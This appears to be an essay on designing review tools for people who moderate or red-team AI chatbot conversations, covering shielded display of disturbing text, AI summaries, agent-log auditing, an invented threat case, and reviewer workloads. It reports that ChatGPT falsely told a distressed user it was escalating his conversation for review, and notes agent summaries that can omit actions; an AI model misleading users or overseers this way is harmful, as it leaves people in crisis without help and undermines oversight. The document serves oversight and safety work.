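This design can't be used for sexual images of children. In many countries, making or possessing one is a crime even if a model generated it, and blurring the image doesn't make the file legal. Testers shouldn't try to get a model to produce one unless the law clearly allows it. If one appears anyway, the tool should lock the file, show no thumbnail or reveal control, and alert the few people legally allowed to handle it.

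**Hate and harassment.** A tester usually needs to know who the model attacked and how. Softened text can convey this, with labels such as "[slur for Japanese people]" in place of the slurs. The exact words should be one click away, because the softening software may mishandle an unusual insult or code word. Engineers will also need the original text to reproduce the failure, and the tool can attach it to the report automatically so the tester doesn't have to read it again. The tool can soften the tester's own earlier prompts in the same way.

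Softening the language of threats and messages about self-harm is dangerous because a person's intention may be apparent only from the wording. "I won't be a problem for anyone after Sunday" could become "The user expects to resolve the problem by Sunday". The reviewer needs the original sentence, its date and what came before it.

But someone has to choose which messages to quote. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, OpenAI objected that the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". A family could make the same objection to a timeline that left out a cry for help. So the timeline should show how many messages lie between quotations and let the reviewer open any of them.

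Reviewers should also see the chatbot's replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Adler found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to the man he studied. When the man asked to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation for review. A reviewer who sees only the user's messages could miss that a person in crisis thinks help is on the way.

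Warning signs may be spread over several conversations or accounts. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry earlier warning signs into a new conversation. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That average could mean that nearly all the summaries were accurate, or that five out of six were perfect and the sixth got the lowest score. OpenAI made the summaries to guide ChatGPT's responses, but a human reviewer could also use them to find the relevant messages, and should then read those messages directly.

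Experts may disagree even when they read the exact words. OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed up to 29 percent of the time about whether a ChatGPT response was desirable, according to Platformer. It makes sense to have a second reviewer judge serious cases before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

**Weapons and cyberattacks.** A summary such as "The chatbot explains how to purify a chemical" could accurately describe either a school experiment or a crucial step in making a weapon. The difference could be one temperature, and a general reviewer wouldn't know which temperature mattered. If the summary included it, the company would spread dangerous information to more people. The general reviewer should see only the category and a button that sends the case to a specialist the company has vetted and authorized. That specialist needs the full text and the user's other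 conversations, since someone can split a procedure into several innocent-looking questions.

**AI agents.** Agent logs are seldom upsetting, but they can be too long to read, so reviewers may need a summary. Each sentence of the summary should link to the actions it describes, in a log that the agent can't edit. The interface should also list the actions that the summary doesn't cover. For example, if an agent takes 1,400 actions to update a website and the summary covers 1,310, the reviewer can check the other 90 for important omissions. Ordinary software can sort this list so that the actions hardest to undo, such as deletions, payments and access changes, come first.

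### One conversation, from flag to decision

In this invented case, a man exchanges 214 messages with a chatbot over nine days. Most are drafts of a thriller in which Cole, a warehouse worker, loses his job and kills his manager, Martin. The conversation is 60,000 words long and takes about four hours to read.

A classifier flags message 147, which contains a killing scene. The case goes to a reviewer named Amira under the label "contains violent scenes", with no score or verdict. Her screen shows a timeline with a few quoted messages. Gray bars replace the other messages, and one is labeled "killing scene, 900 words".

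Amira notices two quotations. In message 12, the man writes, "Cole gets sacked in chapter one. Same as me in March, except I kept quiet." In message 188, he asks, "How early is it light enough to see on Friday?" The chatbot answers as though the question were about the book. She marks the case as "unclear".

Only then does the interface show her the AI summary, so that it can't shape her first impression:

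"The user is writing a thriller about revenge at work. The violence is fictional and the user does not mention a real target. The risk is low."

The first sentence links to a dozen messages. The claim that there is no real target has no link, because no quotation can prove that something is missing. The interface marks the claim as unsupported and offers another way to check it, which is a list of every personal name in the conversation, including the folded scenes, made by a simple program. Cole appears 96 times, Martin 71 times and Dean twice.

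Amira opens the two sentences that mention Dean. One, from message 31, reads, "Dean walked me to the gate in front of everyone." The other, from the killing scene, reads, "Dean turns round at the loading door." The man has apparently used his real manager's name where the story called for Martin. The summarizer treated Dean as a minor character.

Amira opens the paragraph containing the second sentence and finds that the attack takes place at 6 a.m. by the east loading door. She then reads the messages before and after the question about Friday. In all, she has read about 2,000 words and skipped the description of the wounds because it wouldn't affect her decision.

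The man may still be a novelist who based a character on his former boss. He hasn't said he intends to hurt anyone or mentioned having a weapon. A rule that required a stated target, means and time would exclude this case. OpenAI has loosened its criteria for this reason, and it told the Canadian government in a letter that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

Amira recommends an urgent investigation. A colleague who reads the same messages without seeing her recommendation makes the same one. Investigators with access to the account details confirm that someone named Dean manages a warehouse near the man's home, and they call the police that afternoon. The system shows Amira their decision. The team adds the faulty summary to its test cases.

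The name list worked only because the man made a slip. If he had written "Martin" every time, Amira would have had only the remark about losing his job and the question about Friday, and those might not have been enough. A team could reduce that risk by having reviewers read more of a conversation whenever a user compares himself to a violent character.

### Quotas and the right to decline

Amira could find the real name because she had time to look. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to judge a conversation from the shielded display and 12 minutes if she opens the originals. In a seven-hour shift, a reviewer who opens originals in half of her cases finishes about 49, while a careless colleague who never opens them finishes 84. If their manager ranks them by volume, the careless reviewer looks far more productive.

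A company could make its quota fairer by allowing extra time whenever a reviewer opens an original and by judging performance on the errors that audits find. It still needs to log each time a reviewer opens an original, to check whether the shielding is working, but it can study the logs by team and keep them out of individual ratings. Privacy rules, like volume quotas, could discourage reviewers from opening originals. If reviewers have to write a justification each time they open part of a private conversation, they may stop opening ambiguous ones. Letting them pick a reason from a short menu would keep a record without much delay.

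Reviewers should also control how material is displayed, because one person may want every image blurred while another finds the blur more tiring than the pictures. They could set their own defaults for each kind of material, as long as the original material stays available and nobody can turn off the extra checks on serious cases.

Reviewers who choose their own tasks may still be unable to avoid distressing material. The contractors in Cox's report pick tasks from a dashboard, but they see the user's prompt only after they click. A category label shown beforehand would let them skip conversations about suicide. Reviewers should also be able to hand back a mislabeled case halfway through, with pay for the time spent and no effect on their rating. This matters most for contractors, who may fear being offered less work if they decline tasks. Gillespie and colleagues point out that volunteer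 testers depend on whatever protections the organizers choose to provide.

Red-teaming makes the right to decline more complicated. Pendse and colleagues say that effective testing draws on the tester's experience and identity. A Black tester may recognize coded racism that others would miss, and may find it especially painful to play a white supremacist. If that tester declined, the company would lose some expertise. It could ask the tester to advise on what to look for while a colleague writes the prompts, but it shouldn't make either task a condition of further work.

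### Shielding as an excuse for heavier workloads

Critics can reasonably object that employers will use shielding to justify higher quotas. Suppose a reviewer judges 60 conversations a day and opens distressing originals in 30 of them. A better interface cuts that to 15. If the manager then doubles the quota to 120, the reviewer is back to 30 distressing originals a day, with half as much time for each conversation.

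Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support for red-teamers with firefighters' protective gear. The gear is essential, but it also makes it possible to send people into hotter rooms. That risk is a reason to agree on workload limits before introducing the support, rather than to withhold it.

The limit should cover the number of distressing originals a person opens or the hours they spend on such material, because a limit on total items would not reflect the change from 15 to 30. It should also count time spent inventing abuse, since a red-teamer who writes as a predator all morning may have opened very little. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional organization for red-teamers, modeled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It could bargain for paid time to step out of a role and talk about it, which individual contractors have little power to demand.

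A firm limit has a serious drawback when the team is small. If Amira had reached hers at noon, the man's conversation might have waited until the next day. The company would need other trained reviewers on call for urgent threats and would have to pay them even on quiet days.
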